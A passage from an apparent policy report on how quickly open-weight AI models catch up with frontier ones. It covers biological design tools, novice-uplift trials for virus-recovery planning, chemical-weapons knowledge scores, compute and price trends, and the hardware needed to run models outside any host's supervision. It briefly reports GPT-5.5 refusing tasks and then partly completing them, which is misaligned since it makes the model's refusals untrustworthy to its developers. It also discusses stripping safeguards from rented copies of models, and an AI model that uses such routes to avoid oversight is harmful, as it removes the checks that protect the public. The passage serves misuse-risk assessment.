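Many of these models have no lag because their developers publish them immediately. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design released RFdiffusion3 as open-source software in December 2025. This protein design model runs about ten times as fast as its predecessor. Even when a company keeps a model closed, others can catch up quickly. An earlier NTI scan reports that the open-source model Boltz-1 came out six months after its competitor, Google DeepMind's structure predictor AlphaFold 3.

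Specialised models usually need far less training compute than leading language models, so a university group can afford to build one. Export controls on chips are therefore less of an obstacle to building them, and a compute threshold designed for language models would miss most specialised models. Academic biologists also have good reasons to publish their models, since other researchers need them to check and extend the work.

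Only 3% of 375 biological AI tools have safeguards, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary by the think tank BISI of the report of the same name. Of the best-performing tools, 23% had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open-source. About one in seven of the best-performing tools therefore was fully open-source and had high potential for misuse.

Some developers of these models filter out data on dangerous organisms. Wei et al. (2025) considered it unclear how well this works against someone who fine-tunes the model, so they built a set of tests called BioRiskEval to find out. Language models pose a similar difficulty, but the missing data may be easier to put back in these models if public databases contain the relevant sequences.

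The main obstacle to misusing these specialised tools is that they are hard to use without training. General-purpose models could change that by running the tools for the user. SecureBio tests this with nine tasks from a protein design project. GPT-5.5 performed about as well as other leading models on the attempts it didn't refuse, but it refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions. Sometimes it output a refusal and then completed part of the task. Because the specialised tools are already available, the lag that matters for a novice may be how far open general-purpose models trail the frontier.

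### Do models help novices in a laboratory?

High test scores don't show that a novice with a model could do an expert's work. Laboratory work also takes equipment, materials and manual skill, and beginners may not notice when something has gone wrong or know what to ask. Measuring how much a model helps novices takes a controlled trial that compares those who have one with those who don't.

UK AISI tested planning by having people without specialist training write procedures for recovering a virus in the laboratory, using either leading AI models or the internet alone. Those with the models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* described this as making success almost five times more likely, but odds and probabilities differ. If 20% of the internet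 group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean about 54% in the AI group, or 2.7 times the share.

The participants produced written plans. AISI had some AI-generated procedures carried out in a laboratory, which showed that its scoring method was sensible but not that the novices could have followed the procedures. Transformer also reports an internal AISI finding that novices can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with AI help. This is more direct evidence, but it is hard to say how much the AI contributed without success rates or a comparison group.

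In a smaller trial of open-weight models, Reflection AI gave 20 people with no scientific education five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. An expert scored the plans, and nobody did any laboratory work. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero. The average score was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

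The trial had no group working without a model, so it can't support Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help. It was also too small to show whether the two models differ. The average score may be the wrong measure, since one person who succeeds could start a pandemic. The one high score could be due to luck, unusual talent or generous grading, and it would take a larger trial to find out which.

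Neither trial measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, because AISI tested closed frontier models and Reflection AI tested open-weight ones, using different tasks and scoring. A useful trial would give the same laboratory work to three groups, one with a closed model, one with an open-weight model and one with only the internet. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

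Experts may benefit sooner than novices because they already have the practical skills. SecureBio's specialists spent about 22 hours conversing with pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 and judged that its refusals probably limited how much it helped novices. They thought an experienced person might still benefit from its advice on research direction and on where a project was likely to get stuck.

### Chemical and nuclear knowledge

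There is much less data on chemistry. UK AISI found that closed models had passed its 48% baseline for PhD-level chemists by 2025, somewhat later than in biology, but it gave no separate result for open-weight models. Reflection AI tested 13 open-weight models on WMDP-Chem, which has 408 multiple-choice questions that test knowledge related to chemical weapons. Guessing would score 25%. GLM-5.3 scored highest with 78%, followed closely by GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and Beam scored 62%.

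Reflection AI included no closed models in that comparison, so it doesn't show how far open models lag behind closed ones. The questions are also public, so developers can train on them, as OpenAI deliberately did when it tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as it could.

None of these evaluations compares open-weight and closed models on nuclear weapons. SecureBio plans to extend BioTIER to chemical, radiological and nuclear topics, but that would measure refusals rather than knowledge. A lag in nuclear knowledge would matter less than one in biology, because someone building a weapon would still need enriched uranium or plutonium.

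## How fast does the training compute for a fixed capability fall?

The training compute needed to reach a given capability has probably been falling about tenfold a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, puts the range of estimates at threefold to sixtyfold. A developer with a tenth of the compute used to train a new model could match it after one year at the tenfold rate, but would need about two years at the threefold rate.

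If the required compute falls g-fold a year, then after t years it is

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

where C₀ is the compute that the first model needed. Setting gᵗ to 10 gives the time for a tenfold fall, which is ln 10 / ln g years. The table applies the formula to a capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Annual fall (g) | Time to halve | Time to fall tenfold | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
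| 3 | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 1 year | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 60 | 2 months | 0.56 years | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP |

After two years, the slowest and fastest rates give training compute estimates that differ by a factor of 400. The formula assumes that the rate stays constant and is the same for every capability. Both assumptions are doubtful, but they make it possible to compare estimates.

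### Matching GPT-4 with less compute

Epoch AI publishes a table with the ECI scores of many models and, where it can estimate it, their training compute. Anyone can work out a rate from two of them. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and has a score of 126. Google's Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model from June 2024, took 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP and has a score of 119.5. It used 49 times less compute and came out 1.28 years later:

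g = 49^(1/1.28) ≈ 21

DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, gives a very different answer. It took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 6.4 times less than GPT-4, and came out 1.79 years later:

g = 6.4^(1/1.79) ≈ 2.8

The two figures differ partly because neither model exactly matches GPT-4. Gemma 2 9B scores 6 points lower, so 21 is too high, while DeepSeek-V3 scores 7 points higher, so 2.8 is a minimum.

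The Llama 3.1 models allow a rough correction because Meta trained them with the same methods at different sizes. The largest used 32 times as much compute as the smallest and scored 13.5 points higher, or about 9 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, Gemma 2 9B would have needed about 5 times as much compute to reach GPT-4's score, and DeepSeek-V3 could have reached it with about a sixth of the compute it used. The table shows the results for these two models and three others.

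| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | Annual fall since GPT-4 | Corrected for score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-3-small | April 2024 | 2.1 × 10²³ | 121.3 | 63-fold | 22-fold |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 124.4 | 14-fold | 10-fold |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 4.3 × 10²³ | 119.5 | 21-fold | 6-fold |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 9.3 × 10²³ | 131.2 | 6-fold | 13-fold |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133.1 | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |

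The corrected rates are much closer together, with a median of tenfold. They are still rough, partly because GPT-4's score is uncertain. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored only 121.8. With that score as the target, the corrected rates for Gemma 2 9B and DeepSeek-V3 rise to 13-fold and 14-fold.

The other problem is that Gemma 2 9B learned partly by imitating a larger model, and the table doesn't count the compute used to train this teacher. If the teacher took as much compute as Gemma 2 27B, a larger Google model released on the same day, the total would be 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the uncorrected rate would fall from 21-fold to 5-fold. The lower rate is the relevant one for a developer that has to train its own teacher rather than use someone else's.

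### Estimates from many models

The standard historical estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, is that the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a little under a threefold reduction each year, with an original 95% interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. Ho and colleagues fitted formulas to 231 models from that period, relating how well a model predicts text to its parameter count, the amount of training text and its date. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, so the fit also gives a rate for compute.

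Ho later described serious weaknesses in this estimate in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time, which is clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the 95% interval widened to 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The estimate also covers only pre-training, the stage when a model learns from large amounts of text. It leaves out the later training that turns a model into a good assistant or teaches it to reason at length.

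*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses benchmark scores instead. It assumes that a model's capability depends on its training compute F as follows:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute raises capability, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with e^(Δb/k) times less compute. The researchers compared models of different sizes within three families, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, and found an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

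Each family contains only four models, and the result depends heavily on which family is used. The Llama 2 models imply a fourfold fall and the Llama 3.1 models a twentyfold one. Extra compute helped less in the Llama 3.1 family, so the formula attributes more of the progress to better methods and data. Uncertainty within each family widens the range to between 1-fold (no progress) and 50-fold.

The paper also estimates k from all models at once, which gives about threefold. This is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the fit attributes to compute some of the gains from better methods. The paper also compares models of similar capability to see how quickly their training compute fell. These estimates range from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold.

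Ho's best guess in February 2026 was that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. This includes progress in the later stages of training, which the 2024 estimate left out. Epoch AI calculated a slower rate, two- to fivefold a year, from a simple comparison. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but did far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI based its calculation on how scores rose with compute in earlier GPT models.

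### The argument for sixtyfold

The highest prominent estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that studies the risks of advanced AI. The analysis divides the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index into levels five points apart. For each level, it selects the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then fits a line to estimate how fast the compute requirement fell between 2023 and 2025.

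A weighted average of the levels gives 57-fold a year, which the title rounds to 60, but the median is 16-fold. The analysis gives a best guess of twentyfold, well below the title's figure, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

The results for individual levels range from twofold to about 30,000-fold. The highest comes from a line that covers less than seven months and starts with xAI's Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimates took 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which took about a tenth as much and has a higher ECI score. xAI had used far more compute than the best developers needed, so the difference doesn't mean that methods improved tenfold in a week.

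*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives an even more extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. If that happened every month, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

Critics of the MIRI analysis raised this problem and several others. The method always picks the model with the lowest compute estimate, so a model whose compute is underestimated is likely to end up on the line. Because of such errors, an early version of the analysis gave a fall of about 200-fold. Developers of newer models can also prepare for benchmarks that didn't exist when the older models came out, which makes the newer models look more efficient than they are.

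MIRI replied that a few unusual models don't explain the high rates. Without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the weighted average is still 44-fold and the median still 16-fold. The two sides disagreed less than the title suggests. One critic forecast about 13-fold for the year to September 2026, compared with MIRI's 20-fold.

MIRI's own figure for GPT-4's level of capability is a fall of about ninefold a year, measured over more than two years, which is close to the corrected rates from Epoch AI's table. If the fall had been sixtyfold a year, matching GPT-4 would have taken only 6 × 10²¹ FLOP by March 2025. Phi-4, one of the most efficient models to match it by then, used 160 times as much. The sixtyfold rate may describe a few months of rapid catching up after an inefficient model, but it is a poor guide to the rate over several years.

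### Gains that depend on scale

All these estimates assume that better methods reduce the compute needed by the same factor for everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with old and new methods. They removed modern improvements and measured how much more compute the model then needed to predict text equally well. Most improvements saved less than half of the compute. Together, the modern methods were 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that was standard before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlap.

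This is far smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the switch from LSTMs to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The Transformer's advantage grows with scale. In their experiments it rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as they required better predictions, and they extrapolate it to about 350-fold at 2023 compute levels. A better balance between model size and training data produced another gain that grows with scale. With the smaller improvements added, the total is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year.

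Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates the idea with a method that cuts the required compute by a factor of 2 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and by a factor of 1,000 at 10²⁵. Developers with large budgets benefit far more than those with small ones. According to Gundlach and colleagues, better methods may have reduced the required compute only twentyfold in about ten years at the 10¹⁶ FLOP scale, which is less than the gain from better hardware.

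The measured rate also depends on the baseline model. Modern Transformers of growing size seem to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but their advantage over a slightly simpler Transformer stays constant at twofold, so by that comparison they show no progress.

If this explanation is right, the compute needed for a fixed capability may fall quickly at first and then more slowly, because each improvement shrinks the training run needed, and methods that mainly help large runs are less useful for smaller ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to use them. In that case, the compute requirement would eventually stop falling.

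The same paper suggests a reason this might not happen. Developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected to keep increasing their compute. If compute became scarce, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university groups already do.

The experiments are too small to settle the question. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with fewer than 30 million parameters and extrapolated the results for LSTMs across about five powers of ten. They didn't test the effect of better data or of training models to reason. Several models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP came close to GPT-4 or beat it within two years, so any slowdown didn't stop models at that scale from catching up quickly.

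### Better data

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training data, as Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Developers used to train models on poorly filtered web pages. They now select and clean their text carefully and add large amounts of synthetic data written by other models.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea with training runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They combined publicly known training methods from different years between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from the same period. Switching from the oldest data to the newest cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and switching from the oldest methods to the newest cut it by a factor of 3.7.

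The two together improved efficiency by only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Patel and Han suggest this is below the usual threefold a year because their runs may have been too small to show some of the gains, and because they left out synthetic data and measured performance on fairly easy multiple-choice tests. Careful filtering may matter less for large models, which can learn from mediocre text as well.

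If data accounts for most of the gains, how fast followers catch up depends on which datasets they can get. Anyone can download the public collections that Patel and Han used. But Epoch AI says that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for training agents. A follower without that money would have to find substitutes.

### Distillation and longer reasoning

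Distillation makes the final training run look very efficient because the usual figures include only the smaller model's compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute, but its developers couldn't have achieved that saving without the teacher.

It is unclear how much distillation raises the overall estimates. The main analysis in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes models known to be distilled. Including them lowers the rate slightly, from sixfold to about fivefold, which suggests that distillation isn't the main reason for the high estimates. But the test is weak because developers often don't disclose distillation, so the main analysis probably includes some distilled models too.

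Reasoning models cause another distortion because they do better partly by generating many more tokens before answering, which moves some of the compute from training to use. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics tests by as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have achieved.

In MIRI's comparison of two Alibaba models, Qwen3-30B-A3B did better than Qwen2.5-72B, released about seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute, but it used about seven times as many tokens on the Intelligence Index. The extra tokens could cancel out much of the saving in training compute for a company answering millions of questions, though they may hardly matter to someone with a single valuable task, such as writing one working exploit.

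The estimates also miss much of the compute used after pre-training, because developers rarely disclose it. This made little difference when post-training was a small part of the total, but it matters more for recent models trained at length on reasoning and agent tasks.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

The rate at which the training compute needed to match an old capability falls can differ from the rate at which better methods advance the frontier. Researchers can observe the first fairly easily by noting when a model reached some level and how much compute it took, then looking for later models that reached it with less. To measure the second, they would need to know how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach today's frontier, and nobody has used those methods to train models that capable.

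Catching up is often easier than reaching a capability first, because a follower knows that the goal is achievable, can copy published methods and may be able to learn from the first model's outputs. The first developer may also use far more compute than necessary, as xAI did with Grok 3.

Better methods and data account for only part of the progress at the frontier. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that they would have raised frontier capability by 0.3 units a year at constant compute, compared with an actual rise of 0.55 units a year. Most of the rest came from larger training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year. The compute a follower needs to match a given model can therefore fall each year while the compute it needs to match the newest model rises.

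### Which rate to use

| Source | Evidence | Annual fall | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 231 models, 2012–2023 | About 3-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 (later 1.5 to 64) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Benchmark scores and three Llama families | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Models of similar capability | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
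| MIRI | Intelligence Index, 2023–2025 | 16-fold (median) or 57-fold (average) | 2 to 200 around a best guess of 20 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1-fold | Sensitive to the extrapolation |
| Ho, February 2026 | Personal judgement based on earlier estimates | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Patel and Han | Training runs up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 |

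Several estimates are close to threefold a year, but their agreement can make that rate look more certain than it is. The estimates measure different things, and the main one for training compute stops in 2023 and covers only pre-training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three of the estimates, including a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines four measures, including one for image recognition, which improved about 2.5-fold a year, and one for the cost of running language models.

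The best single estimate is that the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls tenfold a year for a developer that can learn from stronger models. This is Ho's best guess, and it agrees with both the corrected GPT-4 comparisons and MIRI's result for GPT-4-level capability. A developer with no access to a stronger model or its outputs would probably progress more slowly, and three- to sixfold a year is a more cautious assumption. Rates above tenfold are also worth considering when planning for a bad outcome, at least for the first year after a new capability appears.

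### From training compute to training cost

Training also becomes cheaper because hardware improves. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. If the required compute falls g-fold a year, the cost falls about 1.5 × g-fold a year. The table shows what this would mean for a training run that initially cost $100 million.

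| Annual fall in compute | Annual fall in cost | Time for the cost to fall tenfold | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.5-fold | 1.5 years | $4.9 million |
| 10-fold | 15-fold | 10 months | $440,000 |
| 60-fold | 90-fold | 6 months | $12,000 |

After two years, a well-funded company could afford the run at the threefold rate, and even a small company or a criminal group could afford it at the tenfold rate. At either rate, better methods reduce the cost much more than cheaper hardware does. With hardware progress alone, the run would still cost $44 million.

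These figures cover only the computing for one successful training run. A developer also has to pay for staff, data and failed experiments, and those costs don't necessarily fall at the same rate. Hardware prices may also fall more slowly for developers that can't buy the newest chips because of export controls.

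## How fast does a fixed capability become cheap to run?

The price of running a model that reaches a fixed benchmark score has been falling about 5- to 13-fold a year. This makes a capability cheap for anyone who uses it through a company's service, but helps much less with running a model at home, because the best open-weight models have grown far too large for a personal computer.

The price of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses. Companies advertise only the price per token, but the number of tokens varies enormously between models, so the best studies measure both.

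### Thirteenfold a year

Epoch AI tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). The detailed data begin in 2023, but coarser evidence suggests a similar rate since late 2021.

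The article's main example is a score of 75% on the science test GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's o3-mini (which the article calls o3), released on 31 January 2025, could reach that score for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for 0.04 cents. The price had fallen 725-fold, or about 80-fold a year, which is much faster than the average of 13-fold a year. At the average rate, the price would have been about 0.6 cents.

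Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year on the mathematics tests and 7- to 10-fold on the games, but not always smoothly. On FrontierMath, the cost changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026). The average rate is therefore a poor guide to when a particular ability will become cheap.

Prices also fall fastest when a level of performance is new, dropping 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate slows steadily in between, a task that initially costs $1,000 would cost about $27 after one year and $3 after two. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, until competitors arrive and the technology improves.

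### Comparing models with the same score

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. They collected token prices from archived web pages between April 2024 and November 2025, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used when Epoch AI tested it. Then they fitted this equation separately for each benchmark:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t + error

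The price is the cost of running the whole benchmark once, and t is the date in years. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, ln(score / (1 − score)). β₁ measures how much the price rises with the score, and β₂ measures how the price changes over time at a fixed score. On GPQA Diamond, β₂ is about −1.67, so the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or about 5.3, each year.

The main results include only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The table compares these results with those for all models.

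| Benchmark | Annual fall, best-value models | 90% interval | Annual fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 1.6-fold |

The programming result is based on 13 data points, and its uncertainty interval includes a price increase. Restricting the sample also makes the price decline look steeper, because an overpriced model from early 2024 could qualify when it had few rivals, while a model from late 2025 had to beat every earlier model. The restriction still makes sense for judging misuse, since an attacker can pick the cheapest model that is good enough.

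Gundlach and colleagues grouped the GPQA Diamond results by score and found that the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest group but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. They suggest that developers of more capable models may have made greater use of distillation or more efficient designs. The difference could also arise because models reached the low scores first, and Epoch AI found that price declines slow over time.

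Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the price of a fixed capability fell 9- to 900-fold a year, with a 40-fold fall for GPT-4's level on graduate-level science questions. Those figures used the price per token, which misses the extra tokens that reasoning models generate. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason for their lower estimates, along with a later starting date and many more models per benchmark.

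### Algorithms, hardware and competition

A model's price can fall because it takes less computation to run, because chips have become cheaper, or because companies have accepted smaller profits. Gundlach and colleagues separate these causes by looking at open-weight models. Anyone with suitable hardware can offer such a model as a service, so hosting companies shouldn't be able to charge much more than their costs. If so, falling prices for open-weight models reflect better technology. Dividing the price drop by the improvement in hardware leaves the contribution of better algorithms. If prices fall faster elsewhere in the market, the extra drop reflects competition.

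| | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Annual fall, all best-value models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Annual fall, best-value open-weight models | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Part due to hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Part due to algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Part due to competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |

The last three numbers in each column multiply to give the first, apart from rounding. The competition figures here compare all best-value models with the best-value open-weight ones. The paper compares closed models with open-weight ones, so its figures may differ somewhat.

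The hardware figure assumes that the cost of computing falls 30% a year, but the Epoch AI estimate it relies on is that performance per dollar rises 30% a year. That is a slightly smaller improvement and would put the algorithmic part at about 3.6-fold. A bigger weakness is that "algorithms" covers everything left over, including better training data and distillation. The estimate also depends on which models are sampled. Among all open-weight models, not just the best-value ones, the price of a given GPQA score fell only 1.2-fold a year, with an interval that includes a price rise.

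Someone running a private copy of a model doesn't benefit from closed companies' price cuts, and benefits from cheaper chips only if they buy or rent new ones. If they keep the same hardware, their cost for a given result falls only as fast as algorithms improve, about threefold a year.

### The whole market

The average price for a given capability has fallen much more slowly than the lowest available price. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that list prices per token, adjusted for the models' ability, fell about 40% a year (95% interval: 10% to 59%), or 1.7-fold a year, between January 2025 and July 2026. They did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

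Zhu's index covers the whole market, including models that are poor value, whereas Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues track the lowest price of reaching a given score. This explains only part of the difference, because even the cheapest models in Zhu's data fell in price more slowly than the other studies suggest. The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of models. In a check on 56 models in 2025, the adjusted price fell about 7-fold a year, or 22-fold when Zhu gave more weight to the models customers used most.

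Nearly all of the decline came from new models that cost about as much as the ones they surpassed. Companies cut the prices of existing models by only about 7% a year. Half of the total decline came in February and September 2025, when several strong, cheap models entered the data.

Zhu couldn't tell whether the price of a completed task fell, because the token counts were measured only once, in the summer of 2026. The counts also covered only 14 of the 87 models that had set Epoch AI's lowest prices, so the result doesn't contradict the 13-fold estimate. The price of the cheapest capable model is the more useful measure for questions about misuse.

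### Why the hardest tasks can get more expensive

The cost of running the record-setting model rose 3- to 18-fold a year on the benchmarks that Gundlach and colleagues studied, even as the price of matching each old score fell. Newer models are often larger and reason for longer. If the price of computation falls tenfold but the next record takes 100 times as much computation, setting that record costs ten times as much as setting the old one did, even though matching the old one now costs a tenth as much. In an extreme case from late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run a version of o3 on the reasoning test ARC-AGI.

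Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how fast scores would have improved at constant spending. Among the best-value models on GPQA Diamond, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 after they controlled for cost. A score of 50% would rise to 79% in a year at the first rate and to 66% at the second. About half of the progress on this test was therefore associated with higher spending. The effect was smaller in mathematics and programming.

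A dangerous ability may likewise be expensive when it first appears, particularly if it takes millions of tokens of trial and error. That cost limits how many people can use it, but probably not for long. At the early rates Epoch AI measured, an attempt that cost $3,000 would cost about $80 a year later.

### What runs on a gaming card

Many of the cheapest models are closed, including GPT-5.6 Luna, so their developers can still refuse requests and ban users. Someone who wants to avoid all supervision needs a model that runs on their own computer.

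In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on a single gaming card were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. It based this on scores from GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Open-weight models of any size were then about three months behind on Epoch AI's index, so the need to fit on one card seems to have added roughly three to nine months.

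Besides the tuning to tests that Epoch AI warned about, small models have room for fewer facts, which matters most for rare expert knowledge.

The evidence from 2026 is less direct but points to a longer lag. Mozilla's September figures show a wide score gap between the best model that runs on a single card and the best open-weight model of any size. Osman's talk *The Desktop Frontier* (2026) forecasts that a model running on a gaming card will match GLM-5.2 in late 2027. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, so the forecast implies a lag of about two years in general ability.

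A two-year lag would be at least twice as long as the one Epoch AI measured. A score gap and one engineer's forecast are weak evidence for such a large change, and a particularly good small model could suddenly shorten the lag. But a plausible reason for a longer lag is that the card still has 32 gigabytes of memory, while the leading open-weight models have become much larger.

### The memory for Kimi K3

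At 4 bits (half a byte) each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters fill 1.4 terabytes. Storing them would take 44 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each. At $2,500 a card, that would cost about $110,000, not counting the machines to connect the cards or the extra memory the model needs while running.

More compression can't make Kimi K3 fit on one card, because each bit would have to represent 11 parameters (0.09 bits per parameter). At 4 bits per parameter, a card can hold at most 64 billion parameters, about 2% of Kimi K3's total. Someone with one card has to wait for a developer to train a much smaller model that is just as good.

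Large open-weight models can be cheap to use and still need this much memory because of a design called mixture of experts. The model has many parts, and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek-R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which greatly reduces the computation. But the next token may need different parts, so the computer has to keep all of them in memory. Gundlach and colleagues found that in November 2025, models of this kind made up much of the best-value range among the more accurate open-weight models.

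A patient user could keep the weights on a solid-state drive and load the necessary parts for each token. DeepSeek-R1 at 4 bits would require loading up to 18.5 gigabytes per token. A fast drive reads about 10 gigabytes a second, so each token would take nearly two seconds and a million tokens about three weeks. Keeping frequently used parts in memory would speed this up. This setup might be fast enough for a few questions, but hardly for an attack that takes tens of millions of tokens.

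### Renting a server

Renting is much more practical. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding Kimi K3's weights takes at least 18 of them. Rental companies usually offer servers with eight chips, so three servers would be enough, with some memory to spare. Specialised rental companies typically charged $2 to $4 an hour per chip in 2025. At those rates, the 24 chips would cost about $50 to $100 an hour, or roughly $1,200 to $2,300 a day. Newer chips have more memory, so a single server can be enough, though each chip costs more to rent.

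Paying a company that already hosts the model is cheaper still. Its servers handle many customers' requests at once, so each customer pays for only a small share of the machine. This is why AISI could buy a full run of DeepSeek V4 Pro on its simulated network for about a dollar. But the host can see and block requests, while someone who rents a whole server can install a version of the model without safeguards.

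| User | What they can run | Time behind the closed frontier | Cost | Who could stop them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer of a hosting company | The best open-weight models | About 3 to 10 months, depending on the test | Often a few dollars or less per task | The host, which can see requests |
| Renter of servers | The same models, with any changes | The same | About $50 to $100 an hour | The rental company, if it learns of the misuse |
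| Owner of servers | The same models, with any changes | The same | More than $100,000 | Nobody, once they have the hardware and weights |
| Owner of a gaming computer | The best small models | 6 to 12 months in 2025, perhaps about 2 years by late 2027 | Under $2,500 for the card | Nobody, once they have the weights |

The size of Kimi K3 adds almost no delay for a criminal group that can already spend thousands of dollars on an attack. The group can rent servers on the day Moonshot publishes the weights, and its main risk is that the rental company will identify it or shut it down. For a person acting alone who wants no company involved, the model's size could add more than a year of delay.

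## Why do followers catch up, and what could widen the gap?

Followers have trained and published highly capable models within months of the frontier developers, on much smaller budgets. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. Lambert (2026), who builds open models at the American research institute Ai2, writes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that many people would have expected such unequal resources to widen the gap, yet the best open models have stayed about six months behind.

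### How a lead spreads

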